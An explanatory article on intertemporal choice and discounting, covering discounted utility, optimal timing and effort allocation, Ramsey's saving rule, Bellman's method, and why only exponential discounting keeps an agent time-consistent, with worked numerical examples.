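# Trading off present against future effort: intertemporal choice and discounting

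## What does it mean to trade off the present against the future?

Intertemporal choice is choice between options whose good and bad effects come at different times. People make such choices when they save for old age or train for a trade, and governments do when they decide whether to build a sea wall. The agent, meaning whoever or whatever is choosing, gives up something at one date and gets something at another, and must decide how much one is worth relative to the other. The usual method is discounting, which means giving less weight to what comes later. Economists have written about these choices since the 1830s.

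Suppose a homeowner is thinking of spending a Saturday insulating her attic. She would do a day of dusty work now, and the benefit would be a warmer house from the first frost and every winter after that for perhaps thirty years. The delay is the time between that Saturday and each of those winters. Her alternatives are to do the job next spring, never do it, or spend the Saturday earning money and pay a builder. Even if the warmth outweighs the work, doing the job on Saturday is worthwhile only if it is better than all of these alternatives.

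To compare warmth with dust, the homeowner needs a common scale. *Utility* is a number for how good an outcome is for the agent at the time it occurs. In *The Positive Theory of Capital*, the Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk describes a brewer who signs a contract in January for ice to arrive in July. A sensible brewer prices that ice by how scarce ice is in summer, not by how plentiful it is in winter. Similarly, the utility of a warm room in February depends on how good it is for the homeowner in February, even if she decides during a heatwave.

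She must also decide how much February's utility counts today. A *discount function* gives the weight of utility at each delay, usually 1 for now and less for later. The *discount factor*, written δ, is the weight of utility one period ahead relative to utility now. If δ is 0.9 per year, a unit of utility next year counts as 0.9 of a unit now. If the same factor applies again, a unit the year after counts as 0.81. The *discount rate* is the proportional rate at which the weight falls with delay. For yearly steps, δ = 1/(1 + rate), so a factor of 0.9 gives a rate of about 11%. A patient agent has a factor close to 1 and a rate close to zero.

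The *horizon* is the last date the agent takes into account. For the attic it might be thirty years away, when the insulation wears out. An agent with no last date still has an *effective horizon*, because the weights 1, δ, δ² and so on add up to 1/(1−δ). With δ at 0.9, this year and all later years together weigh as much as ten undiscounted years.

### The discounted-utility sum

Paul Samuelson, then a young American economist, put these pieces together in a five-page article of 1937, "A Note on Measurement of Utility". With time cut into years, the value today of a plan that runs to year T is

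u(c₀) + δ·u(c₁) + δ²·u(c₂) + … + δᵀ·u(c_T)

where c₀, c₁ and so on stand for consumption in each year (whatever the agent uses up or enjoys then) and u turns consumption into utility. The agent picks the plan with the largest total. Because one factor applies over and over, this is exponential discounting; hyperbolic discounting, in which the rate falls as the delay grows, has quite different consequences for an agent's plans.

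In the simplest case, an agent chooses between 100 units of utility now and 120 in a year. If δ is its annual discount factor, the later option has a present value of 120δ, which exceeds 100 only if δ is greater than 100/120, or about 0.833. The agent therefore waits if its discount rate is below 20% a year. If the 100 and the 120 are sums of money, the choice is weaker evidence of how much the agent discounts the future. Someone who takes the 100 may be impatient, but may also doubt that the 120 will come, or need the cash for this month's rent.

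The same calculation applies to the attic, with more terms. Suppose the homeowner values her lost Saturday at 100 units and the benefit in each of the next thirty winters at 12, with the first winter a year away. Undiscounted, the benefits total 360. Discounted at 10% a year, they are worth about 113 today, so she should do the work. At 12% they are worth about 97, so the change in discount rate alone means she should not.

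*Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) discusses several assumptions behind the discounted sum. Since only the weighted total counts, a steady life and one with large ups and downs are equally good if their discounted totals are the same. Using the sum also means assuming that consumption at one date does not alter the value of consumption at another, so last night's Italian dinner has no bearing on whether to eat Italian or Thai tonight. Samuelson himself later conceded that yesterday's wine affects how one ranks wine against milk today. A single discount rate must also apply to everything the agent cares about. If people discount different goods at different rates, Frederick and colleagues remark, one would have to speak of "banana time preference" and "vacation time preference". Finally, the agent must judge each offer by its effect on their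 whole plan of consumption, which is difficult for someone who has no such plan.

### What small rates do over a century

The choice between a discount rate of 1% and one of 5% makes little difference over a year or two but largely determines the result over a century, because the weight given to future outcomes shrinks by the same proportion each year and the reductions compound. The table gives the value today of 100 units received after various numbers of years.

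| Delay | at 1% a year | at 3% a year | at 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 99.0 | 97.1 | 95.2 |
| 10 years | 90.5 | 74.4 | 61.4 |
| 50 years | 60.8 | 22.8 | 8.7 |
| 100 years | 37.0 | 5.2 | 0.76 |

At a discount rate of 1% a year, 100 units a century from now are worth about 37 today. Raising the rate to 5% reduces that to about 0.76, a nearly fiftyfold drop.

Governments trade off the present against the future whenever they weigh a project with distant effects. In *The Social Discount Rate*, a primer for policymakers, Broughel (2020) calculates that 10,000 lives saved in a hundred years count as 3,697 lives saved today at a discount rate of 1%, 520 at 3%, and one at 10%. The economists Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus disagree about how much climate action is worth its cost. In *Discounting for climate change*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves attributes their disagreement almost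 entirely to their discount rates, 1.4% for Stern and 5% for Nordhaus.

Even a discount rate that sounds negligible greatly reduces the weight given to the distant future. The Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey used a rate of about three quarters of one per cent as an illustration in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928). At that rate, utility a century from now counts for half as much as utility now, and utility two centuries from now counts for a quarter. In an earlier after-dinner talk, reproduced in part in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics*, he had found the effect of discounting rather comforting. He told his friends that the world will cool and everything will die, but that "its present value at compound interest is almost nothing".

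### Money, consumption and utility

A discount rate always applies to a particular quantity, and many arguments about "the" discount rate go wrong because the two sides are discounting different quantities.

Money is the least controversial thing to discount. If a bank will lend to the homeowner or take her deposits at 5%, then $100 now and $105 next year are interchangeable, however patient or impatient she is, because she can turn one into the other. Ramsey wrote that someone who can borrow or lend at a given rate must discount extra money at that rate, while their rate for utility "may be quite different".

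Greaves defines the discount factor for consumption as the most consumption an agent would give up now to have one more unit later. It depends heavily on how well off the agent expects to be. Suppose the homeowner consumes $20,000 worth of goods a year and expects to consume $40,000 worth in twenty years, when an extra dollar's worth will do her half as much good as it does now. She would give up at most 50 cents' worth today for a dollar's worth in twenty years, a discount rate of about 3.5% a year. The rate can also be negative, as it is for Böhm-Bawerk's brewer, who would give up more than one block of ice in January to get one in July.

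The homeowner may still weigh *utility* equally at the two dates. Her consumption rate of 3.5% would then come entirely from a later dollar buying her less utility. So over the same twenty years, one person can have a rate of 5% for money, 3.5% for consumption and zero for utility without contradiction. She does seem to be saving too little, because at 5% interest a dollar in twenty years costs her only 38 cents today, and she values it at 50. If she saves more, her later consumption rises and her present consumption falls, which closes the gap between cost and value.

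The distinction matters in practice when officials put a dollar value on a life. The legal scholars Arden Rowell and Cass Sunstein hold that once an analyst has assigned monetary values, the analyst is discounting only money. Broughel disagrees, arguing that the dollars merely measure the value of the lives, so discounting them reduces the weight given to the lives. He seems right on this point. Nobody can deposit a saved life and collect interest on it, so an analyst who discounts lives needs a reason beyond the one that justifies discounting cash.

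### Pure time preference

There are many reasons to give a later benefit less weight. It may never arrive, or the agent may be dead by then, or richer, or have different tastes. Frederick and colleagues use "time discounting" for caring less about a future consequence on any ground at all, and keep "time preference" for the narrower thing, a preference for utility now over the same utility later. *Pure time preference*, written ρ, is the part of the discount rate that rests on lateness alone, once risk, growth and lost opportunities are out of the account. If lateness is the only thing at work, the factor in Samuelson's sum is δ = 1/(1+ρ). (Many economists, and Greaves too, write δ for the rate itself, so in their work a patient agent has a δ near zero.)

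Pure time preference, ρ, has to be separated from the effects of risk and growth. Böhm-Bawerk separated it from risk. A lottery ticket with one chance in a hundred of winning £100 is worth about £1, and he insisted that this markdown is a premium for uncertainty, unconnected with interest. A claim on the Rothschilds, as safe as anything in his day, would need no such markdown, yet people would still pay less than its face value if it fell due next year. The American economist Irving Fisher found a way to remove growth as well. His diagram plots this year's consumption against next year's, and it shows how a person would trade one for the other if consumption were the same in both years. An extra unit would then do equal good in either year, so any remaining tilt towards this year is pure time preference.

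In ordinary speech, "patience" can refer to any of these things. A student who will not wait for a larger prize might have a high ρ, or might have learned that adults break promises. When the word refers to an agent's discounting of utility, a more patient agent has a higher δ, and a perfectly patient one has a δ of 1. People have long disagreed about whether anyone has good reason for a ρ above zero, and the definition does not settle the question.

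### Where the idea came from

The subject begins with John Rae, a Scottish economist who asked in 1834 why some nations grow richer than others. Adam Smith had pointed to the amount of labour a nation puts into producing capital. Rae thought this amount depended on a psychological trait he called the "effective desire of accumulation". He thought it was strong where people cared about their heirs and had habits of restraint, and weak where life was short and dangerous, so he held that sailors and soldiers were spendthrifts. In the 1880s, Böhm-Bawerk added that people systematically underrate their future wants, and began to treat the choice between present and future as an allocation problem, like dividing a budget between housing and food. According to Econlib's *Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk*, he also explained interest by the expectation of higher income and by the fact that production takes time,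 so that resources available today can yield more than the same resources later. In 1928, Ramsey asked how much a nation should save, and answered by adding up utility over all future time, at first without discounting. His article had little effect during the Depression, when the pressing problem was idle factories, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019), it became the natural starting point for work on the long run only by the early 1960s. Fisher published his two-year diagram in 1930. Samuelson's 1937 formula then extended the analysis to any number of periods and combined all the motives that Rae and his successors had discussed into a single number.

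Samuelson wanted to measure utility, and the discounted sum was a step in his procedure, as Fievet (2021) shows in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*. In the procedure, a person receives a lump of income, earns interest on whatever they have not yet spent, and chooses how to spread their spending over a given period. If they maximise a discounted sum, the path of their spending shows how quickly extra income loses its value for them. The interest rate at which they would spend evenly shows their discount rate, which Samuelson made constant "for simplicity".

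He wrote that it was "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise a sum of this kind, and he disavowed any link between utility in his sense and welfare. Economists soon used the formula both to describe how people behave and as a standard for how a rational agent ought to behave, though he had intended neither. Frederick and colleagues attribute this to its simplicity and its likeness to the compound-interest formula, since nobody had yet produced evidence that it was true. In 1960 Tjalling Koopmans added to its standing by deriving it from a short list of plausible-looking axioms, although he too did not claim that it was realistic or right.

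## How is the best spread of effort and resources over time worked out?

An agent can use Samuelson's sum to compare any two plans, but there are usually far too many plans to compare them all. Economists instead take one plan and check whether moving a little work or spending from one date to another would improve the total. If the plan is the best one, no such move would improve it.

### When to take a reward that grows

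In the simplest problem the agent makes only one decision, which is when to act. A forester can fell a stand of trees once, and the timber gains volume every year she leaves it. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, write the value today of acting at time t as a product:

V(t) = R(t) × G(t)

Here R is the size of the reward at that time and G is the discount function. Over a short wait, the percentage change in their product, V, is roughly the sum of the percentage changes in R and G. If the timber gains 8% a year while G falls by 5% a year, V rises by about 3% a year and the forester should leave the trees standing. The agent should therefore wait while the reward's growth rate exceeds the discount rate, and act when the two are equal.

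In one worked case, the reward grows by one unit a year and the discount rate is 0.05. After t years the reward is t units, so its proportional growth rate is 1/t, which falls to 0.05 at t = 20.

| Year of collection | Reward | Growth rate of reward | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 20% | 3.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 10% | 6.1 |
| 20 | 20 | 5% | 7.4 |
| 30 | 30 | 3.3% | 6.7 |
| 40 | 40 | 2.5% | 5.4 |

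An agent who waited from year 20 to year 40 would collect twice as much, but the weight on that reward would fall by more than half. The same calculation applies to choices between two fixed dates. At this discount rate, a reward must grow by about 28% over five years to be worth the wait. It grows by 33% from year 15 to year 20, so the agent waits, but by only 25% from year 20 to year 25, so the agent takes it in year 20. The discount rate is constant throughout, though an onlooker might conclude that the agent had become less patient around year 20.

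If the reward grows at a constant percentage rate, there is no best future date to collect it. At 6% growth and a 5% discount rate, waiting another year is always worthwhile, so the agent never collects anything. At 4% growth and the same discount rate, it should collect immediately.

The rule is reversed for losses, which the agent should put off for as long as they grow more slowly than the discount rate. Suppose the cost of repairing a leaking roof grows at 1% a year after one year, 2% after two, and so on. At a discount rate of 5%, the owner should repair it in year five. If the cost never grew faster than 5%, she would postpone the repair forever. Tannira and Bettencourt call such endless postponement seemingly rational but ruinous, and compare it to runaway debt.

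The decision depends only on the gap between the reward's growth rate and the person's discount rate, so someone may take a reward early just because they expect it to stop growing. Food spoils and money in the bank earns interest, so a person who discounts both at the same rate would still look more impatient about food.

The discount rate can also change with age. Tannira and Bettencourt treat retirement as a single decision and use the yearly risk of death as the discount rate. This risk rises over a career while wage growth slows. The two rates cross between ages 62 and 67, close to when Americans retire. But they get this result only by setting the risk of death at 65 to about 0.7% a year, whereas in life tables it is between 1% and 1.6%, so the match is weak evidence that people retire for this reason.

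### Dividing a task

Most work can be split up. Suppose a worker must finish a 30-hour task within three periods, and the unpleasantness of working e hours in a period is e²/2. Each extra hour then adds unpleasantness roughly equal to the number of hours already worked in that period, so the tenth hour is about twice as unpleasant as the fifth. The worker's discount factor is 0.9 per period, and the aim is to minimize the discounted total unpleasantness.

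Imagine moving a few minutes of work from the first period to the second. The worker saves at a rate of e₁, the cost of extra work in the first period, and pays at a rate of e₂, which counts for only 0.9 as much. If e₁ is larger than 0.9e₂, the move helps. If it is smaller, the opposite move helps. At the best plan neither does, and the same argument applies to the second and third periods:

e₁ = δ·e₂ = δ²·e₃

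Effort is therefore multiplied by 1/δ each period, a rise of about 11%. The hours must add up to 30, so e₁ × (1 + 1.111 + 1.235) = 30, which gives about 9.0, 10.0 and 11.1 hours in the three periods.

The discounted cost of this plan is 134.5. Working 10 hours in each of the three periods would cost 135.5, less than 1% more, while leaving everything to the last period would cost 364.5. When each extra hour of work in a period costs more than the one before, even a fairly impatient worker has good reason to start at once and loses little by ignoring discounting.

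The best spread of work depends on how quickly extra hours become unpleasant. *Temptation* (2024) considers people who divide work between two days a week apart. If every hour in a day is equally unpleasant, someone with a discount factor below 1 who can swap early and late work one for one does all of it on the later day. If each extra hour is worse than the last, they spread it. In the 30-hour task, suppose the discount factor is still 0.9 but unpleasantness is measured by the hours to the power 1.1 instead of their square. Each extra hour is then only slightly worse than the last, and the best plan becomes about 2.5, 7.1 and 20.4 hours. A researcher who sees only how someone splits the work cannot tell whether that person discounts steeply or finds each extra hour only slightly worse, so *Temptation* separates the two by changing the rate at which people can exchange early work for late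 work.

So far an hour of work has achieved the same amount in every period. Kaufmann (2021), in *Projection Bias in Effort Choices*, gives the example of Betsy, a student whose assignment would take 18 hours at today's speed. A lecture tomorrow and office hours the day after will teach her shortcuts, and each will make an hour of work achieve 1.5 times as much as an hour the day before. She does not discount, but she should still work more each day because later hours get more done. Her best plan is to work about 2.2, 3.2 and 4.9 hours on the three days (Kaufmann's own rounded figures are slightly higher), a little over 10 hours in all.

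Kaufmann remarks that a worker who discounts by δ solves the same problem as one whose productivity rises by a factor of 1/δ each period. Both do spread their effort in the same proportions, raising it by a factor of 1/δ each period, but the worker whose productivity rises needs fewer hours in total. For 30 hours' worth of work and a δ of 0.9, the discounting worker puts in 30 hours and the other about 26.7.

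Work can also be more valuable when done early. A programmer who first writes good tests, or a researcher who first learns the statistics, gets more from that work by the deadline than from the same hours at the end. Suppose that work already done grows by 20% each period. An hour moved one period earlier is discounted less, so it weighs more heavily on the worker, but it achieves 1.2 times as much. With a discount factor of 0.9, 1.2 × 0.9 is 1.08, which is more than 1, so the earlier hour is the better choice and effort should fall by a factor of 1.08 each period instead of rising. The table compares the cases. In the third row the task is 30 times what an hour achieves in the first period, and in the fourth it is 30 times what an hour achieves in the last.

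| Case | First period | Second | Third | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| δ = 0.9 | 9.0 | 10.0 | 11.1 | 30.0 |
| δ = 0.9, productivity rises 10% a period | 7.2 | 8.8 | 10.8 | 26.9 |
| δ = 0.9, finished work grows 20% a period | 8.8 | 8.1 | 7.5 | 24.5 |

If finished work grew by about 11% a period, growth would cancel out discounting, and the worker should work the same hours in every period. This is the same comparison the forester makes, but with the growth of a unit of work instead of timber.

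### Spreading consumption

An agent with savings faces the same problem with the signs reversed, since consumption is good and each extra unit does less good than the one before. *Optimal Savings I*, on the teaching site QuantEcon, starts with an agent eating a cake that neither grows nor spoils. If the agent saves a small slice h of today's portion for tomorrow, it loses h times today's *marginal utility* (the good that one extra unit does) and gains h times tomorrow's marginal utility, multiplied by the discount factor. Under the best plan, the loss equals the gain.

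If the agent can invest what it does not eat, a unit put aside today becomes 1 + r units tomorrow, where r is the return. The condition is then

u′(c₁) = δ·(1 + r)·u′(c₂)

where u′ stands for marginal utility. Economists call this the *Euler equation*, after the eighteenth-century mathematician Leonhard Euler. It holds between every pair of neighbouring dates at which the agent is free to move consumption in both directions. Someone who would like to borrow against next year's salary and cannot may be stuck with too little consumption now.

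The growth rate of consumption also depends on the *curvature* η, the percentage by which marginal utility falls when consumption rises by 1%. If η is 2, an extra dollar does a quarter as much good once consumption has doubled. Suppose also that r = 5% and ρ = 1% a year, and that the agent plans to consume 100 units both this year and next. A unit saved returns 1.05 units next year, worth 1.05/1.01 or about 1.04 after discounting, a gain of about 4%. As the agent saves more, next year's consumption rises relative to this year's and the gain shrinks. It disappears when next year's consumption is about 2% higher, because marginal utility is then about 4% lower.

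Ramsey obtained the general result in 1928 by asking what an agent gains if it postpones a little consumption for an instant and earns interest on it. Marginal utility must fall at the rate r − ρ. If consumption grows at rate g, marginal utility falls at rate ηg, so

g = (r − ρ)/η

This is the *Keynes–Ramsey rule*. John Maynard Keynes had shown Ramsey a short verbal argument for how much a nation should save, but that argument fails with discounting. The version with ρ comes from Ramsey's own equations. With r = 5%, ρ = 1% and η = 2, consumption grows at 2% a year.

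The answer also holds over a longer period. At 2% a year, consumption doubles in about 35 years. A dollar invested for that long grows to about $5.70. Each of those dollars does a quarter as much good as a dollar does today, and utility 35 years from now has a weight of about 0.71. Multiplying the three numbers gives almost exactly 1, so the agent gains nothing by moving a dollar between the two dates.

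The Keynes–Ramsey rule is the growth-against-discount rule applied to a single dollar. A saved dollar earns r, but a dollar buys less utility as the agent grows richer, so the utility the saved dollar will buy grows at r − ηg. Setting that rate equal to ρ gives Ramsey's result. The forester has to wait for a date when the two rates are equal because she cannot change how trees grow, whereas the saver can keep them equal at every date by adjusting how much to spend. If η were zero, adjusting spending would not affect the first rate, and the agent would spend everything at once if r were below ρ and never spend anything if r were above ρ.

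Tannira and Bettencourt find the same pattern in the market for an exhaustible resource such as oil. An owner too small to affect the price would sell the whole stock on the date when its discounted price is highest. If every owner did that, the price would collapse. The market settles only when the price, less the cost of extraction, rises at exactly the discount rate, so that no owner gains by selling sooner or later. The economist Harold Hotelling worked this out in 1931.

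When the return is lower than ρ, the rule gives a negative growth rate for consumption. Ramsey concluded that consumption would fall towards bare subsistence, with the agent using up all its capital and borrowing until it could only just stay alive after paying the interest.

#### Where to start

The Keynes–Ramsey rule gives the growth rate of consumption but not its starting level. Consider someone who lives off $1 million invested at 5%, with ρ = 1% and η = 2 as before. They could start by consuming $25,000, $30,000 or $35,000 a year and satisfy the rule in each case, as long as consumption then grows at 2% a year. If they start at $35,000, the money runs out after about 65 years. If they start at $25,000, it never runs out, but wealth grows faster than spending and much of it is never spent. Wealth and spending grow at the same rate only if they start at $30,000.

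The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general formula for an economy of this kind. The agent should save a share (r − ρ)/(ηr) of income, which is 40% in this example. The *transversality condition* is the extra requirement that rules out useless hoarding. For a person with a definite lifespan, Ramsey's condition was instead the amount of capital they feel they must leave to their heirs. If they live long enough, they save at first and later run the savings down, which Ramsey called "splashing".

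The encyclopedia entry also uses values of ρ and η from economists' work on climate change. Nordhaus's 3% and 1 give a saving rate of 40% and growth of 2% a year, as 1% and 2 do above. So we cannot tell from a saver's behaviour under one steady return whether they care less about later utility or merely expect to need the money less. Stern's 0.1% and 1 give a saving rate of 98%, which the entry calls outlandish. Much of the reason it is so high is that, in the model, all income is a return on capital and the return stays at 5% however much capital there is. Still, values that look harmless separately can have absurd results together. Government economists use the same rule in reverse to choose a discount rate for consumption.

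### Working backwards

Moving a unit between two dates can test a plan. To build one, an agent can use dynamic programming, a method the American mathematician Richard Bellman developed and named in the 1950s. The agent looks for a *policy*, a rule that gives the best action in any situation it faces, instead of choosing a whole series of actions at once. It starts with the last decision, where there is no future left to consider, and works back.

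In the 30-hour task, the last period is easy. Whatever work remains, the worker must do all of it, and W hours cost W²/2. In the second period the worker therefore knows what it will cost to leave work undone. With W hours left, they choose e to minimise

e²/2 + 0.9 × (W − e)²/2

and the answer is to do about 47.4% of what remains. The discounted cost of finishing from there is about 0.474 × W²/2. Using that figure in the first period, the worker finds that they should do about 29.9% of the task. That is 9.0 hours out of 30, then 47.4% of the remaining 21, or 10.0, and finally 11.1. The plan is the same one as before.

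The policy is more useful than the list of hours because it still applies if the worker falls behind the original schedule. If they are ill throughout the first period and do nothing, they have 30 hours left and two periods to go. Under the policy, they should then do about 14.2 hours in the next period and 15.8 in the last.

When there is no last period, the agent has nowhere to begin. Bellman's method still works, because the value of the future obeys an equation. Let v(x) be the most discounted utility that an agent can get from a cake of size x. QuantEcon writes the *Bellman equation* as

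v(x) = the largest value, over all portions c, of u(c) + δ·v(x − c)

The agent gets u(c) from today's portion, c, and leaves x − c for tomorrow, when it will face the same kind of problem with a smaller cake. The best total it can get from tomorrow on is v(x − c), which is worth δv(x − c) today. So v(x) is the largest value of u(c) + δv(x − c) that the agent can reach by choosing c. A function v that satisfies this equation for every size of cake sums up the whole future in one number, and the agent only has to weigh today's portion against what is left.

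For a utility function with constant curvature, the solution is to eat the fraction 1 − δ^(1/η) of the remaining cake each period. At a δ of 0.9, that is 10% if η is 1 and about 5% if η is 2. Both agents discount future utility equally, but the one with more curvature eats more slowly because lean periods later would hurt it more.

The Euler equation follows from the Bellman equation. When the agent eats the best portion today, an extra crumb is worth as much eaten now as saved for tomorrow, so today's marginal utility equals δ times the marginal value of cake tomorrow. Tomorrow the agent will again divide the cake so that a crumb is worth the same eaten or saved, so the marginal value of cake tomorrow equals tomorrow's marginal utility. Substituting this gives u′(c₁) = δ·u′(c₂).

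### What the models assume

Like Samuelson's sum, these models assume that the utility of each date doesn't depend on what happens at the others. In the 30-hour example, eleven hours in the third period are equally burdensome whether the worker arrives rested or exhausted from the second. If tiredness carries over, moving an hour from one period to another also changes how burdensome the hours around it are, and e₁ = δ·e₂ no longer gives the best plan. The agent can still use Bellman's method by counting its tiredness as part of its situation, but this makes the problem larger.

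The models above also treat returns as known. Ramsey assumed that no misfortune would sweep savings away, and he considered wars and earthquakes his most serious omission. He did not think a low interest rate could account for them, because a disaster destroys the principal as well as the interest. QuantEcon's *Cake Eating III* replaces the cake with a harvest that grows from saved seed by an amount the agent cannot predict. The agent averages v over the possible harvests and arrives at a policy for each size of harvest instead of a fixed schedule.

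Uncertainty about growth can change whether it is worth waiting for a reward, even when the average growth rate is known. For a reward whose growth varies randomly around a steady average, Tannira and Bettencourt show that an agent who dislikes risk should subtract ησ²/2 from the average growth rate, where σ measures the size of the swings. If the average is 6% a year, the swings are 20% and η is 2, the agent should subtract four percentage points. An agent with a discount rate of 5% would wait for a reward sure to grow at 6%, but should treat this one as if it grew at 2% and take it now.

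Finally, the agent must be able to find the plan. The simple fraction for the cake depends on constant curvature, and QuantEcon notes that with other utility functions there is usually no formula for the solution. QuantEcon's *Cake Eating II* calls the cake problem too simple to be useful without changes, and once it is changed, a computer has to approximate the answer. The original problem is then mainly useful for measuring the approximate method's error, because its exact solution is known.

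People who plan without a computer also have to predict how they will feel. Kaufmann studies workers with *projection bias*, who expect their future distaste for work to be closer to their present distaste than it will be. If Betsy expects a level halfway between her present and actual future distaste, she works about 1.5, 2.75 and 5.5 hours, leaving too much for the last day. By Kaufmann's cost function, this is only about 3% worse than the best plan. The loss can be far greater when a task brings no reward until it is complete. A student may start work each morning when she feels fresh, give up each evening when she is tired, and do nearly all the work for an exam without reaching the grade she wanted. Kaufmann shows that this can happen even with a very small bias, though the smaller the bias, the narrower the range of rewards for which it happens.

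## Why do some ways of discounting make an agent abandon its own plans?

Kaufmann's student abandons her plan each evening because she misjudged how tired she would be. An agent that predicts everything correctly can also abandon its plans if its discount rate falls as the delay grows. Such an agent lacks *time consistency*, the property that the plan an agent judges best today is the one it will still judge best later if it learns nothing new.

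### A preference reversal

Suppose an agent can have 100 units of utility on day 30 or 115 on day 32. It discounts hyperbolically, giving utility at a delay of t days the weight 1/(1 + 0.1t). Both rewards are certain, so the agent lacks one good reason for weights of this shape, which is not knowing how risky it is to wait.

On day 0, the 100 units have a weight of 1/4 and are worth 25.0. The 115 units have a weight of 1/4.2 and are worth 27.4, so the agent plans to wait for them. On day 30, the 100 units are available at once and are worth 100. The 115 units are still two days away, with a weight of 1/1.2, and are worth 95.8, so the agent takes the 100. This switch is called a *preference reversal*, and it happens even though neither reward has changed and the agent has learned nothing new.

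The two extra days matter more when they are close. Lengthening a delay from 30 days to 32 reduces the weight by just under 5%, while lengthening it from zero to two reduces it by 17%. A 15% larger reward makes up for a reduction of at most 13%.

Exponential discounting cannot produce a reversal, because waiting two more days multiplies a reward's weight by δ² however far away the reward is. The agent prefers the later reward if 115δ² is more than 100, which requires a daily δ above about 0.933. The table compares the hyperbolic agent with an exponential one whose δ is 0.95.

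| Seen from | Hyperbolic: 100 on day 30 | Hyperbolic: 115 on day 32 | Exponential: 100 on day 30 | Exponential: 115 on day 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 25.0 | 27.4 | 21.5 | 22.3 |
| Day 20 | 50.0 | 52.3 | 59.9 | 62.1 |
| Day 26 | 71.4 | 71.9 | 81.5 | 84.5 |
| Day 27 | 76.9 | 76.7 | 85.7 | 89.0 |
| Day 30 | 100.0 | 95.8 | 100.0 | 103.8 |

The hyperbolic agent switches its preference from the later reward to the earlier one between day 26 and day 27. The exponential agent values the later reward about 4% more than the earlier one on every day. If its discount factor δ were 0.9, it would prefer the earlier reward throughout.

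People often answer questions about money as a hyperbolic discounter would. *The Development of a Theory of Rational Intertemporal Choice* (Loewe, 2006) reviews the experiments. In 1981 the economist Richard Thaler asked people what sum in a month, a year or ten years would be as good as $15 now. The median answers were $20, $50 and $100, which imply yearly discount rates of 345%, 120% and 19%. In a 1995 experiment by Kirby and Herrnstein, 34 of 36 people preferred a smaller, earlier sum when it was close and a larger, later one when both were moved further off. The experimenters kept adjusting the delays until a person switched or the questions ran out, so they were bound to find about as many switches as there were. Loewe also mentions a study he ran with two colleagues, in which discount rates no longer fell with delay once people learned what interest rate each choice implied. Some of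 the pattern may therefore come from difficulty with compound interest. Other experimenters have found preference reversals in pigeons, and researchers have since looked for hyperbolic discounting in language models.

### Which discount functions keep an agent to its plans

Robert Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked when a person who keeps reconsidering a plan will stick to it. He proved that if the weight on a future outcome depends only on its delay, only exponential discounting guarantees this. That includes not discounting at all, which is exponential discounting at a rate of zero.

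A short version of the proof uses only three days. Let w(t) be the weight at a delay of t days, with w(0) = 1. Today the agent decides how to divide something between tomorrow and the day after, and the decision depends on the ratio w(2)/w(1). Tomorrow those two days will be at delays of zero and one, so the same decision will depend on w(1)/w(0). The agent is sure to keep to its decision only if the two ratios are equal, which requires w(2) = w(1)². The same reasoning gives w(3) = w(1)³ and so on. If we write δ for w(1), the weights are 1, δ, δ², δ³ and so on, which is exponential discounting.

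Loewe illustrates the result with Alex, who can watch a fixed number of hours of televised sport over a weekend, and for whom each extra hour in a day adds less than the one before. Under Loewe's utility function, Alex should divide his hours in proportion to each day's weight. Suppose he has 11 hours and hyperbolic weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3. On Friday he plans to watch for 6, 3 and 2 hours. On Saturday he has 5 hours left, and Saturday now counts twice as much as Sunday, so he watches for 3 hours and 20 minutes instead of the planned 3. With 7 hours and exponential weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/4, he would plan to watch for 4, 2 and 1 hours, and on Saturday he would still want to split the remaining 3 hours into 2 and 1.

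Strotz's theorem applies only when weights depend on delay. He gives the example of champagne on 26 September, his birthday. If he values it less in June because September is far away, its weight will rise as the day approaches. But if the weight comes from the date being his birthday, it stays the same. Weights attached to calendar dates can therefore vary from one date to another in any pattern without causing a reversal.

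The computer scientists Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, found the general rule for artificial agents, which may use a different set of weights at every step. Write d_k(t) for the weight that the agent at step k gives to a reward at step t. The agent is time-consistent in every possible environment exactly when, for each k, there is a positive number α_k such that

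d_k(t) = α_k · d₁(t) for every t from k onwards

An agent can scale all its weights up or down as it ages without abandoning its plans, as long as any two future dates keep the same weights relative to each other. Suppose it at first counts date B half as much as date A, and later 0.8 times as much. Given a choice between 0.65 units at A and 1 unit at B, it will at first prefer the 0.65 units, because the unit at B is worth only 0.5 units at A. Later the unit at B is worth 0.8, so the agent will switch to it. Whenever the relative weight changes, a reward at A between the old and new values will produce a reversal like this.

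| Weight at step k of a reward at step t | Time-consistent? |
|---|---|
| δ to the power t − k | Yes |
| 1/(1 + 0.1(t − k)) | No |
| 1 for the current step and a fixed number of later ones, then 0 | No |
| 1 up to a fixed date, then 0 | Yes |
| 1/t² | Yes |

Strotz's theorem doesn't cover the weights 1/t² because they depend on the date. At step 10, the agent gives the next step 0.83 times the weight of the current one, and at step 100, 0.98 times. The agent becomes more patient with age but never reverses a plan.

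Lattimore and Hutter show that a fixed look-ahead, a common way to build a program, can make an agent postpone a reward forever. In one example, an agent can collect a single reward, worth 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. It values rewards at the current step and the next equally and ignores later ones. At the first step it prefers 2/3 at the next step to 1/2 now, so it waits. At the second it prefers 3/4 to 2/3 and waits again. The same happens at every later step, so it never collects the reward. An exponential agent with a δ of 0.9 plans to take the 3/4 at the third step, and does. Game-playing programs often search a fixed number of moves ahead without this problem. Lattimore and Hutter suggest this is probably because most strategy games do not offer rewards in this pattern.

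Small departures from the rule do less harm. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent's loss, judged by its initial weights, is at most the sum of the changes in its weights from each step to the next. For example, if each reward lies between 0 and 1, an agent with a δ of 0.9 that calculates only 50 steps ahead loses at most about 0.06 out of a possible total of roughly 10. The agent that looks only one step ahead does so badly because some date's weight jumps from 0 to 1 at every step. But even small changes can add up to a large loss if they recur at every step.

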